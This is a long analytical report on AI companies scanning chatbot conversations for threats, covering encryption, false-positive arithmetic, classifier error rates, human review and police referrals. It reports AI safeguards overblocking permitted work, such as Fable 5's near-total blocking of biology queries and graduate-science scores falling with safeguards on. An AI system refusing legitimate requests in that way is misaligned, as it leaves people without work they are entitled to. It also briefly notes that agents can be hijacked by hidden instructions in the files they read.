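The last row of the table favours the critics. A scanner that compares fingerprints reveals almost nothing about a photo that doesn't match, whereas a scanner for intentions has to interpret everything. Abelson and colleagues described a crude version that uses a Europol list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns. On ordinary phones, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Today's models judge context far better, which should reduce mistakes, but only because they extract more meaning from what innocent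 people write. Defenders of scanning for intentions have to argue that the stakes are higher, because finding a planned attack can save lives, while a match with a known image usually comes after the abuse.

### A diary, a letter, a word processor and an adviser

A diary is the easiest comparison, because its owner wants no reader, and a manufacturer that inspected every diary it made would plainly be conducting a search. The EFF argues that a single chat can expose the kind of detail that people once locked away in a handwritten diary. But unlike a diary, an assistant can answer questions, including ones about explosives. The comparison is strongest when someone writes to an assistant mainly to think, and weakest when they want it to do something.

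A postal service should not open a letter to a friend, but the friend may read it and, if it contains a threat, call the police. An AI company is both carrier and recipient. Its role as recipient seems to support reporting a serious threat, since most people would accept that from a friend. However, the friend knows the writer and responds to one letter, while the company applies a policy to millions of strangers. American law on stored email gives only limited help because it is unclear how that law applies to AI conversations. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, examined a warrant application that appeared to treat ChatGPT prompts as stored communications without specifying which of the law's categories of provider OpenAI belonged to.

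A cloud word processor is technically the closest match to an AI assistant. The company holds readable text on its servers and processes it constantly to save it, search it and correct the spelling. Most writers would still be outraged if the company's staff read a draft crime novel because software had flagged the murder. Having to process text to provide a service therefore does not entitle a company to judge it. Unlike an assistant, a word processor does not contribute to the writing, but the assistants built into word processors are removing that difference.

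An assistant resembles a paid adviser, such as a doctor or therapist, in that it both listens and answers. Cheon and colleagues use this comparison, along with private messages, as a model for when companies may report users. Advisers must keep confidences but may generally break them when there is a serious and often imminent risk to someone's life or safety, and some must also give a warning. People confide similar things to assistants, which have no professional duty to protect those confidences. Therapists also learn about dangers while helping the patient, and do not have someone else check every session for crimes.

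Most personal conversations with an assistant are best compared to conversations with an adviser. This comparison supports reporting a serious threat that comes to the company's attention, but it gives little support to having people routinely read conversations that merely sound alarming.

### Encrypted messengers, phones and agents

The comparison with client-side scanning becomes much closer when assistants move into encrypted messengers. Knodel and colleagues examined three ways to reach Meta AI in WhatsApp. The first two, asking it something through the search bar and opening a separate chat with it, don't involve encrypted content because the user is writing directly to Meta's model. The third is to type "@Meta AI" in a conversation with friends, which brings the company into an exchange that WhatsApp otherwise encrypts.

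End-to-end encryption should stop outsiders from learning anything about a message's content, even whether it contains a given word. In the formal definition, an attacker who knows only a message's length cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than chance. Whether the message contains a threat is one such function. A scanner that reports the answer to an outsider therefore breaks the guarantee, even if the report is a single yes or no and nobody else reads the message.

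Knodel and colleagues then ask four questions about an assistant that handles encrypted messages:

1. Does the model run on the user's device? If so, it is fully compatible with encryption, provided that any training on the messages stays on the devices of the people in the conversation.
2. If it runs elsewhere, does the server process readable text? If so, it is incompatible.
3. If the server protects the text, does it use cryptography or special hardware? Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, but one company estimated the cost for a language model at about $5,000 per word. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip, are practical, but researchers keep finding ways to break into them.
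4. Does anyone else use a model trained on the messages? If so, it is incompatible, because models can memorise training data and repeat it.

They also recommend using encrypted messages only to fulfil the user's own requests, which would rule out anyone scanning them for crimes. The rule does not cover questions a user asks an assistant directly, so their work supports strict limits on assistants that read messages between friends but mostly does not apply to ordinary chatbot conversations.

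Meta has since gone beyond the standard for direct questions. In May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which runs on sealed hardware that Meta says it can't see into. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) quoted the company describing it as a space to explore ideas "without anyone watching". A company that promises this can hardly deny that the conversation is a private space. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can then scrutinise the assistant, a problem for any provider that keeps no readable copy. According to MySmartPrice's *Meta Launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp for Private AI Conversations*, Meta also plans a feature called Side Chat, which will let users consult the assistant about their ongoing conversations, so their friends' messages will go into the sealed hardware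 as well.

When a model runs entirely on the phone, the main arguments for scanning no longer apply. The provider doesn't need to receive the text to answer it, and isn't a party to the conversation in any practical sense. A scanner that reported what people asked such a model would exactly fit the 2021 researchers' definition of client-side scanning. The provider is still responsible for its product, but it could meet much of that responsibility by having the model refuse requests on the spot, as a spam filter blocks messages, without reporting them to anyone.

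Phones often combine the two arrangements. In Apple's system, as Knodel and colleagues described it in early 2025, simpler requests stayed on the device, harder ones went to sealed hardware on Apple's servers, and some could go to ChatGPT if the user agreed. If the user was logged in to an OpenAI account, OpenAI's policies then applied to those requests. So when someone asked for a summary of a strongly encrypted message they had received, its contents could end up in ordinary server-side processing.

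Agents extend scanning to everything they can open. An agent that sorts someone's files has to read them, and a classifier that checks whatever the model reads will check them too. An agent can send even the private notes that worried Abelson and colleagues to a server-side scanner, without any change to the phone. The user gave the agent access, but for a particular job, and the people who wrote the emails in the user's inbox never agreed to any of this.

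Providers have a strong reason to monitor agents, which can do damage by themselves. They could do this while respecting users' privacy by mainly checking what an agent does, such as sending data to a stranger or running an attack tool, and by not treating the contents of the user's files as evidence against the user. They would still have to examine the files, though, to find hidden instructions that could hijack the agent.

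### Harm without error

A scanner that never made a mistake could still do harm if people stopped writing things because of it, which is called a chilling effect. Abelson and colleagues warned of a significant chilling effect on free speech, and the EFF expects the same of chatbots without privacy protections, though neither offers data. The EFF's examples are people asking how to get abortion pills, protect themselves at a protest or escape an abusive relationship.

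There is some evidence from other technologies that surveillance affects what people read. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study of Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass internet surveillance by the American government. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the news. Reading an encyclopedia is legal and readers had little reason to expect trouble, so the result suggests that awareness of surveillance alone can deter people from reading about a subject. But page counts can't show who stayed away or why, and fear of a government may not carry over to a company.

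Nearly half of the respondents in the survey by Tran and colleagues discussed their health with a chatbot they didn't trust to keep it private, but this is weak evidence that a lack of privacy doesn't deter people. The researchers surveyed only ChatGPT users, so they missed anyone whom the lack of privacy had put off entirely. They also asked which topics people discussed, not which ones they avoided. Their study appeared more than a year before the Florida arrest made the news, and many users may not have known that a chat could lead to police involvement. A better test would compare what people write before and after they learn about scanning and reporting.

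The harm done by a chilling effect also depends on the topic. If would-be hackers stop asking an assistant for malware, scanning has worked. But someone with violent thoughts who stops mentioning them may be no less dangerous, and the company loses its warning. Cheon and colleagues note that people may seek help in private conversations with AI, whatever task they came for. Scanning for violence could therefore silence some people whom an assistant might have persuaded to see a doctor or call a friend.

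## False positives when the thing sought is rare

Messaging services carry many billions of messages a day. Abelson and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that if a scanner wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, someone would have to check millions of innocent messages. They were thinking mainly of the cost to companies. Facebook alone had 15,000 human moderators, and its critics wanted twice as many.

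Applied to assistants, the argument runs like this:

1. Every scanner flags some innocent conversations.
2. Companies scan so many conversations that even a low error rate produces a huge number of wrong flags.
3. Dangerous users are rare, so wrong flags greatly outnumber correct ones.
4. A wrong flag does harm, because a stranger may read a private conversation, and the user may lose an account or get a visit from the police.
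5. So scanning everyone harms many innocent people for each dangerous person it finds.

The strength of the false-positive argument against scanning depends on how rare dangerous users are and on what happens after someone is wrongly flagged. An error rate of one in a thousand doesn't measure either. A large number of mistakes proves little on its own, since spam filters make many and hardly anyone wants to abolish them.

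### Base rates and precision

The base rate is the share of all users who really are what the scanner is looking for. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The two are connected by a formula:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, s is the share of true cases the scanner catches, and f is the false positive rate, the share of innocent users it flags. The numerator is the correct flags and the denominator is all flags.

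Nobody knows the real figures for violence, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an assistant has a billion weekly users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, is planning violence. The scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a week it would flag 900 people who were planning violence and about a million who were not, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 2,085 full-time reviewers.

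The table compares this case with a scanner that makes a hundredth as many false positives, and with a condition that affects 0.15% of users. The scanner catches 90% of true cases throughout.

| Target | Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags a week | Wrong flags a week | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for violence | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 2,085 |
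| Plans for violence | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% | 23 |
| Common condition | 0.15% | 0.1% | 1,350,000 | 1,000,000 | 57% | 4,900 |
| Common condition | 0.15% | 0.001% | 1,350,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 2,800 |

When the target is rare, catching more true cases barely improves precision. A scanner that caught everyone planning violence would add only 100 correct flags to the million wrong ones. Reducing the false positive rate helps far more, but the rate would have to fall below one innocent user in a million for half the flags to be correct. Even if ten times more people were planning violence than assumed, precision would still be under 1%.

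A flag is nevertheless strong evidence. In the first row, a flagged user is about 900 times as likely to be planning violence as a user picked at random, but is still almost certainly innocent.

The critics' case is stronger on privacy than on cost. Every week, strangers would read the private conversations of a million innocent people to find 900 others. A large AI company could pay for the 2,085 reviewers, who would be about a seventh of the number Facebook had.

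If one in ten of the people the same scanner checked were planning violence, 99% of its flags would be correct. This is an argument for scanning people whom the police already have some reason to suspect, which is close to Abelson and colleagues' position that a court should authorise each scan.

### How small risks add up

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. The table counts users per week, but a scanner usually checks messages or exchanges, and each check can produce a false flag. If a scanner wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends 1,000 messages a year has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%, of being wrongly flagged that year. With a billion such users, about ten million people would be wrongly flagged each year, even though this scanner's error rate is a hundredth of that of Abelson and colleagues' hypothetical scanner.

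Mistakes don't fall at random, though this calculation assumes they do. A novelist who writes about a murder every day may set off the scanner repeatedly, while someone who only asks for recipes may never do so. Fewer than ten million people are therefore affected, but some of them have a much higher than 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each year.

### Signs of suicidal planning

The 0.15% base rate comes from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users then, so that was over a million people a week, as Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) noted. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible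 signs of psychosis or mania. At that lower base rate, about 39% of the flags from the illustrative scanner with a 0.1% false positive rate would be correct.

A scanner for suicidal planning therefore faces a much easier problem than a scanner for planned violence. But OpenAI's estimate should be read with care, because the company had to detect the conversations before it could count them. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users would flag a million people in a billion even if nobody was suicidal. If such a detector flagged 0.15% of users in total, the true share would be only about 0.056%, and about two flags in three would be wrong. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rate. It warned that small differences in measurement have a large effect on such numbers and that its estimates might change materially. The true share could also be higher than 0.15% if the detector missed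 many cases.

The estimate also covers only what people wrote, not what they did afterwards. Abelson and colleagues cited a similar gap in child welfare, where only 1% to 2% of cases involve a child at imminent risk of serious harm. Even if a scanner were excellent at finding distress, someone would still have to work out which few people were in immediate danger.

OpenAI accepted this arithmetic in a footnote, writing that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test "may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". At that rate, the illustrative scanner would flag about eleven healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI concluded that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

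The number of false positives depends on the threshold, the score at which a classifier raises a flag. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds in response. A lower threshold catches more of these cases, but unless the classifier improves, it also flags more people who are fine. Abelson and colleagues worried about the opposite choice, in which a company sets the threshold high enough to keep the number of alarms manageable and then misses most of the serious cases.

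### Error rates that companies have measured

The best public figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, for what is allowed and what is not, and uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute checks the model's internal activity while it writes each answer. If the detector's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

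The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that did not affect the answers. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier version had refused 0.38%.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including any flagged correctly. Since hardly anybody asks for help with such weapons, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which is a good result for a classifier working on open-ended text. But most flags could still be wrong. If one query in a million were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one flag in 500 would be correct. And if every query were equally likely to be flagged, a person who sent 1,000 queries a year would have about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. That may be tolerable when a flag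 only blocks an answer, but such a flag would be a very poor reason to call the police.

The false positive rate is also partly a choice. Cunningham and colleagues decided how many false alarms to accept before they compared classifiers. They set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each one resisted attack, to get as much protection as they could at that rate.

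An average of 0.05% can hide a much higher rate for some people. The first version of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a standard chemistry test, but 26% of those in a graduate-level one. If one query in a thousand were a graduate-level chemistry question, a 26% error rate on those questions would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, and a company watching the average might not notice. In the same paper, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the smaller ones didn't understand the chemistry well enough.

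Companies sometimes choose to accept false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It accepted many false positives because otherwise it would have had to risk misuse or delay the whole model by weeks. The classifier had a deliberate "safety margin", meaning that it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and cut these blocks by about 85% in its own tests. With the models it released in September, some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, because that model is better at hacking, and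 expected them to keep blocking some harmless requests.

False positives affected specialists most. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% with its safeguards on. Exam questions are harmless, so a fall of that size suggests that the safeguards interfered with a large share of innocent material.

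Anthropic has named the three categories in which its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but not the rates themselves: biology, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced AI. The rates affect customers' bills because Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before Claude has written anything only in those categories. It does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but it also charges customers whose requests are blocked by mistake.

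### The missing precision figures

All of these figures concern classifiers that block or redirect an answer. Other flags can lead to human review, a ban or a referral, which is a provider's report of a user to the police or another authority. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a precision figure for those flags in its main public accounts of monitoring.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to report on their automated moderation. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate for account flags. OpenAI wrote that the violations behind account closures typically come from manual review, and that experts regularly check the reviewers' work. It also reported that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on a measure that combines precision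 with the share of true cases caught, but it did not give the earlier score, so the new one can't be calculated.

Later documents don't give error rates either. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions "human oversight and safeguards" against mistakes but refers readers to separate data files for the statistics. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also refers readers to separate files. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's methods, from classifiers to blocklists, but not how often any of them is wrong. OpenAI will face stricter duties in Europe from January 2027, including a risk assessment, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU*.

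Even a published accuracy figure could mislead. The scanner in the first row of the table is right about 99.9% of users, but a scanner that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999% of them. Precision for each category is the figure that matters, because a respectable average across all moderation could conceal a violence scanner whose flags are nearly always wrong.

Appeals are the closest thing to outside evidence of mistaken bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) shows that the company reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4%, in the second half of 2024. A year later it reversed 1,700 after 52,000, or about 3%, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on the developer site DEV. In the first half of 2026 the share rose to about a tenth. The figures don't show whether Anthropic was banning more people by mistake, whether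 it had become better at admitting mistakes, or whether innocent people had become more likely to appeal.

### Why text is hard to judge

An image from a list of known abuse material is illegal no matter who has it, but a sentence about killing someone may be a threat, a line from a play, a quotation in an essay on terrorism, or something a person types in anger and soon forgets. The words can be identical in all four cases, so even a scanner with excellent language skills can't tell them apart unless the surrounding text helps.

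Counting suspicious words flags innocent people. Europol's 5,000-word list, for example, would flag hunters and novelists. Abelson and colleagues considered it a hard problem in itself to work out the topic and intent of large amounts of text.

Professional work can also trigger false positives. A recruiter for cybersecurity firms posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had been pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to fill jobs in offensive security, where companies pay people to attack their systems and find the weak points. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter. This is one person's unconfirmed story, but it is plausible, because the résumé of someone who breaks into computers with permission looks a lot like that of someone who does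 it without permission.

For some categories, even experts disagree about the right answer. OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental health conversations, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a user is in danger is a different task, but hardly an easier one. If specialists disagreed that much about flags, nobody could say exactly which flags were false.

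### Unequal errors

Mistakes also fall more heavily on some groups than others, because classifiers make more errors on material that differs from their training data. Abelson and colleagues expected this to be a problem for minority languages in general, and gave the example of Albanian. If a scanner's list of words to flag includes Albanian slang for drugs and guns, but its developers had little ordinary Albanian text for training, it may treat innocent Albanian speakers as suspects.

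A group with ten times the usual false positive rate gets ten times as many wrong flags per person. When the target is rare, the share of the group's flags that are correct is also about ten times lower. If Albanian speakers were such a group, almost all the flags reviewers saw from them would be wrong. Reviewers might learn to ignore these flags, which would be bad for anyone in real danger, or, worse, conclude that Albanian speakers are unusually suspicious.

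OpenAI's earlier moderation model had limited support for languages other than English. The September 2024 version improved in 98% of the languages that OpenAI tested, and it did better in Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian than the old model had done in English. This doesn't show whether the new model is as good in those languages as it is in English, and Albanian is not among the languages that OpenAI named.

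Unequal error rates would be easier to find in AI assistants than on phones. Abelson and colleagues thought that moving scanners onto people's devices would make fairness harder to monitor and weaken the incentive to monitor it. An AI company scans on its own servers, so it can count its flags by language at any time. Publishing those counts would be simple and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

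### Context, combined signals and mild responses

Defenders of scanning have three good replies, and they don't all help with the same cases.

Today's classifiers take context into account, which a list of words can't do. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence for this. An earlier system of theirs judged the user's request and the model's answer separately, and it refused 0.073% of real traffic. A classifier that judged the answer together with the request refused 0.038% and was also harder to fool. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so the comparison is imperfect. They also trained their low-compute detector on scores averaged over 16 tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, so that one alarming word would not trigger it.

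Context helps most when the text contains the answer. If a user has spent an hour on chapter three, a good model will recognise that they are writing a novel. But if someone types one furious paragraph about a colleague and then closes the window, neither a model nor a human reader has anything else to judge it by.

Another reply is that companies can combine several signals, which in principle can raise precision greatly. Suppose a second check also flags 90% of the real planners in the first row of the table but only 1% of the innocent people. Precision would rise from 0.09% to about 7.5%. A third check of the same quality would raise it to about 88%, although the three together would miss 27% of the planners.

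Combining checks helps much only if they make different mistakes. Someone who writes thrillers looks alarming on Monday, on Tuesday and in the summary of the whole week, always for the same reason, so three checks that share this blind spot are not much better than one. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern on a set of attempted attacks. The scores from two ordinary classifiers were more alike than the scores from one of them and a detector that checks the model's internal activity, and the less similar pair worked much better together. For threats of violence, the most useful extra signal would probably be a different kind of fact, such as a named target, a date or an attempt to buy a weapon.

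The most persuasive reply to the critics is that a wrong flag does almost no harm when the response is mild. When ChatGPT detects distress, it may suggest a crisis helpline, remind the user to take a break or move the conversation to a safer model. Offering a helpline to a million people who don't need it takes a few seconds of each person's time, and it might matter a great deal to 1.35 million others, so the critics' argument fails here. Distress is also common enough that reviewing every flag would take thousands of people, which is another reason to respond automatically.

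Mild responses to flags can still do harm when there are many of them. When Anthropic switched Fable 5's biology users to a weaker model, each switch was a small annoyance, but together they made the model useless for professional biologists. Repeated false flags can also lead to a harsher response if the company keeps count, as Anthropic does when it tightens its filters for repeat violators. It would be safer not to count a flag against anyone until a person had checked it.

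None of this justifies severe responses to rare targets. If a company called the police on every flag in the first row of the table, officers would visit about 1,100 innocent people for each person who was planning violence. Companies have human reviewers check flags to prevent this, but even if the reviewers recognised all 900 real planners, they would have to refer fewer than one in every 1,000 of the innocent people whose conversations they read for half of the referrals to be correct.

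## Human review and reports to the police

Companies use human review to catch false positives. This works fairly well for photographs, because a reviewer can usually see at once that a flagged picture shows a cat. Reviewing a conversation is often much harder, because the reviewer has to predict what a stranger will do. Companies have wrongly treated harmless users as threats and have also missed real ones.

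### What a reviewer can judge

The context that OpenAI gives its reviewers lets them dismiss many false flags. For example, a reviewer who sees that a question about hacking is part of a student's homework can dismiss the flag in a minute or two.

The text helps much less when someone really has written a threat and the reviewer has to decide whether they mean it. The reviewer doesn't know whether the hated ex-girlfriend exists, whether the writer owns a gun, or whether the police have been to the house before. The reviewer can only read the conversation, and can't ask a question or ring the writer's sister as a friend could.

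Even clinicians who can question a person are bad at predicting violence. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the research and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than about one in three of their predictions of violence. They had been judging institutionalised patients who had already been violent, a group in which violence is far more common than among ChatGPT users. Later studies found that clinicians do better than chance, but not by much. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, which is sensible, but they developed their expertise with patients they could meet.

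Reviewers are also under pressure from two sides. Almost every flag for a rare danger is wrong, so reviewers get used to dismissing them and miss real cases, which look much like the others. But dismissing a flag about a future killer may become international news, while a police visit to an innocent user rarely makes the news at all, and this leads reviewers to make unnecessary reports. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

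### The first reader

If each new reader needs a separate justification, as Cheon and colleagues argue, a user loses some privacy as soon as a reviewer opens a flagged conversation, even if the reviewer then dismisses the flag. Defenders of scanning tend not to count this loss, because they treat a false flag as harmful only once it leads to a ban or a police visit.

A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, will never meet the user and soon forgets the conversation intrudes much less than a boss or husband who reads it. Few patients mind laboratory technicians handling their intimate information. But patients know that the laboratory exists, and the technician does not decide whether to call the police. Banned users can at least appeal, but users whose conversations a reviewer reads and clears will probably never find out.

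One woman who did this work felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living", according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Besides the reviewers who look for danger, other people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026).

Human review protects innocent people from bans and arrests by showing their conversations to strangers, and more careful review requires reading more of what they wrote. People who worry mainly about wrongful punishment should want more review, while those who worry mainly about privacy should want less, or a scanner that flags far fewer people.

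Companies could reduce the harm of human review by hiding the user's name and contact details until a reviewer has found a credible threat, and by telling people afterwards that someone had read their chat. OpenAI's description of its safeguards mentions limited access, secure systems and confidentiality, but neither of these measures. In the long term, the company plans to automate detection fully and send only critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small, highly vetted team. Staff would then read fewer conversations, but software would decide, with no one checking, which cases they see.

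### When the companies tell the police

OpenAI's public rule on police reports has changed considerably in a short time. In August 2025 the company wrote that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. This rule, as Gizmodo also described it, allowed reviewers to report a case but apparently did not require them to.

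By April 2026, OpenAI had made its wording firmer. It now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In serious cases, staff first investigate further and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. The company also loosened the test so that it can report someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time, reasoning that a dangerous person may not tell a chatbot these details.

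The new test is hard to apply. A target, a weapon and a date are the main signs that a threat is imminent. Without them, the reviewer has to rely on how long the user has dwelt on violence, how much detail they give and how angry they sound, and novelists and people in distress can score highly on all three. OpenAI had a strong reason to replace the old test, which had failed badly in Canada, but the change must have increased the number of innocent people the company reports.

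Anthropic has explained much less. Its privacy policy gives it a general right to share data to protect people's safety. The arrest in Florida suggests that a reviewer must first judge a threat credible, but users can't look up what counts as credible.

OpenAI has also added responses that don't involve the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this keeps happening. Ending a chat automatically doesn't reduce the user's privacy, because nobody has to read it, but it removes something that might have calmed a lonely and angry user.

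### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in the post *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no earlier figure for comparison.

The number is small, at about one referral for every four million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, and it comes to a little over two a day. If OpenAI kept referring threats at the third-quarter rate, it would send about one referral for every 300 of its child abuse material reports.

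But governments sent OpenAI only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would volunteer about fourteen times as many warnings in six months. So most ChatGPT conversations that reach the police in an emergency now do so because OpenAI chose to send them.

NCMEC reviews each child abuse report before passing it to the police, so someone outside the company has looked at the evidence. There is no equivalent clearing house for threats of violence, so the police officer who opens one of these referrals is the first outsider to judge it.

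OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, as Rijo (2026) explained in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Investigators said that for about two months he had talked with ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

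He denies guilt through his lawyer, who also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious fault, because the meaning of a line about killing someone depends on whether it opens a conversation, answers a question from the chatbot, or continues a story the two were writing together. OpenAI's reviewers look at context because they think single messages mislead, and police and judges need that context at least as much.

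Two examples chosen by OpenAI, one of them in dispute, can't show how often referrals are right. To show that, the company would have to publish how many flagged conversations its staff read, how many they referred, how many the police took seriously and how many ended in charges or treatment. The first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with a new edition every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but, as Rijo noted, has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

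### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company concluded that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk, so it banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

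In this case the classifier flagged the right person eight months before the shooting, and human reviewers took the flag seriously. The failure came in the human decision about whether to tell the police, the step that is supposed to make scanning safe. OpenAI justified its high bar for reporting by arguing that sending police to people's homes without warning can distress young people and their families, and that reporting too readily would harm users' privacy. After the shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its new rules. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised to the town.

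It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had been to the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken away guns that they later returned. OpenAI knew what the teenager had written and the police knew about the guns, but neither knew both, which is the best argument for reporting more readily. But a visit in June might have ended like the earlier ones. The ban achieved little because the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killings.

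Hindsight can also make the decision seem worse than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the accounts it banned that summer for similar conversations belonged to people who have never hurt anyone. If there were five, the staff who wanted to call the police were clearly right, but if there were five thousand, their rule would have sent officers to thousands of homes to reach this one user.

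### Thresholds and staffing

In 2021, critics predicted that companies would set high thresholds to keep the work manageable, and would miss serious cases as a result. Tumbler Ridge fits only half of that prediction. OpenAI did set a high threshold and miss a serious case, but it set the threshold high mainly because it feared reporting too many people. A dozen people had time to debate the one account, so a shortage of staff does not explain what happened.

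A Pulitzer Center article describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A company can also miss cases because it isn't looking for them. In ChatGPT's early years, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Khaleej Times). OpenAI has since built alerts to warn parents of such signs, but they do not always work, as Ella Chakarian reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

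If a company lowers the threshold or hires more reviewers, more strangers read more innocent conversations. It can't reduce missed cases, false alarms and privacy losses at once with the same scanner. It needs a better scanner, or it has to decide which of the three matters least.

### A former Goldman Sachs analyst

In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in South Palm Beach, Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He was a former Goldman Sachs analyst, according to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. He also wrote down the places she often went and threatened her family, according to *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he was soon arrested. A court gave him eight years' probation and two years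 of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

This was a correct flag. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but he had named a victim, set a deadline and noted where to find her. His former girlfriend had good reason to want the police to know, even if the chance that he meant it was small.

The case also shows how much easier the decision is when the writer supplies all the details. OpenAI could have reported this man under the strictest version of its rule. The loosened criteria are meant for people who write much less, and his case doesn't show how well reviewers judge those people.

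### The Florida diary

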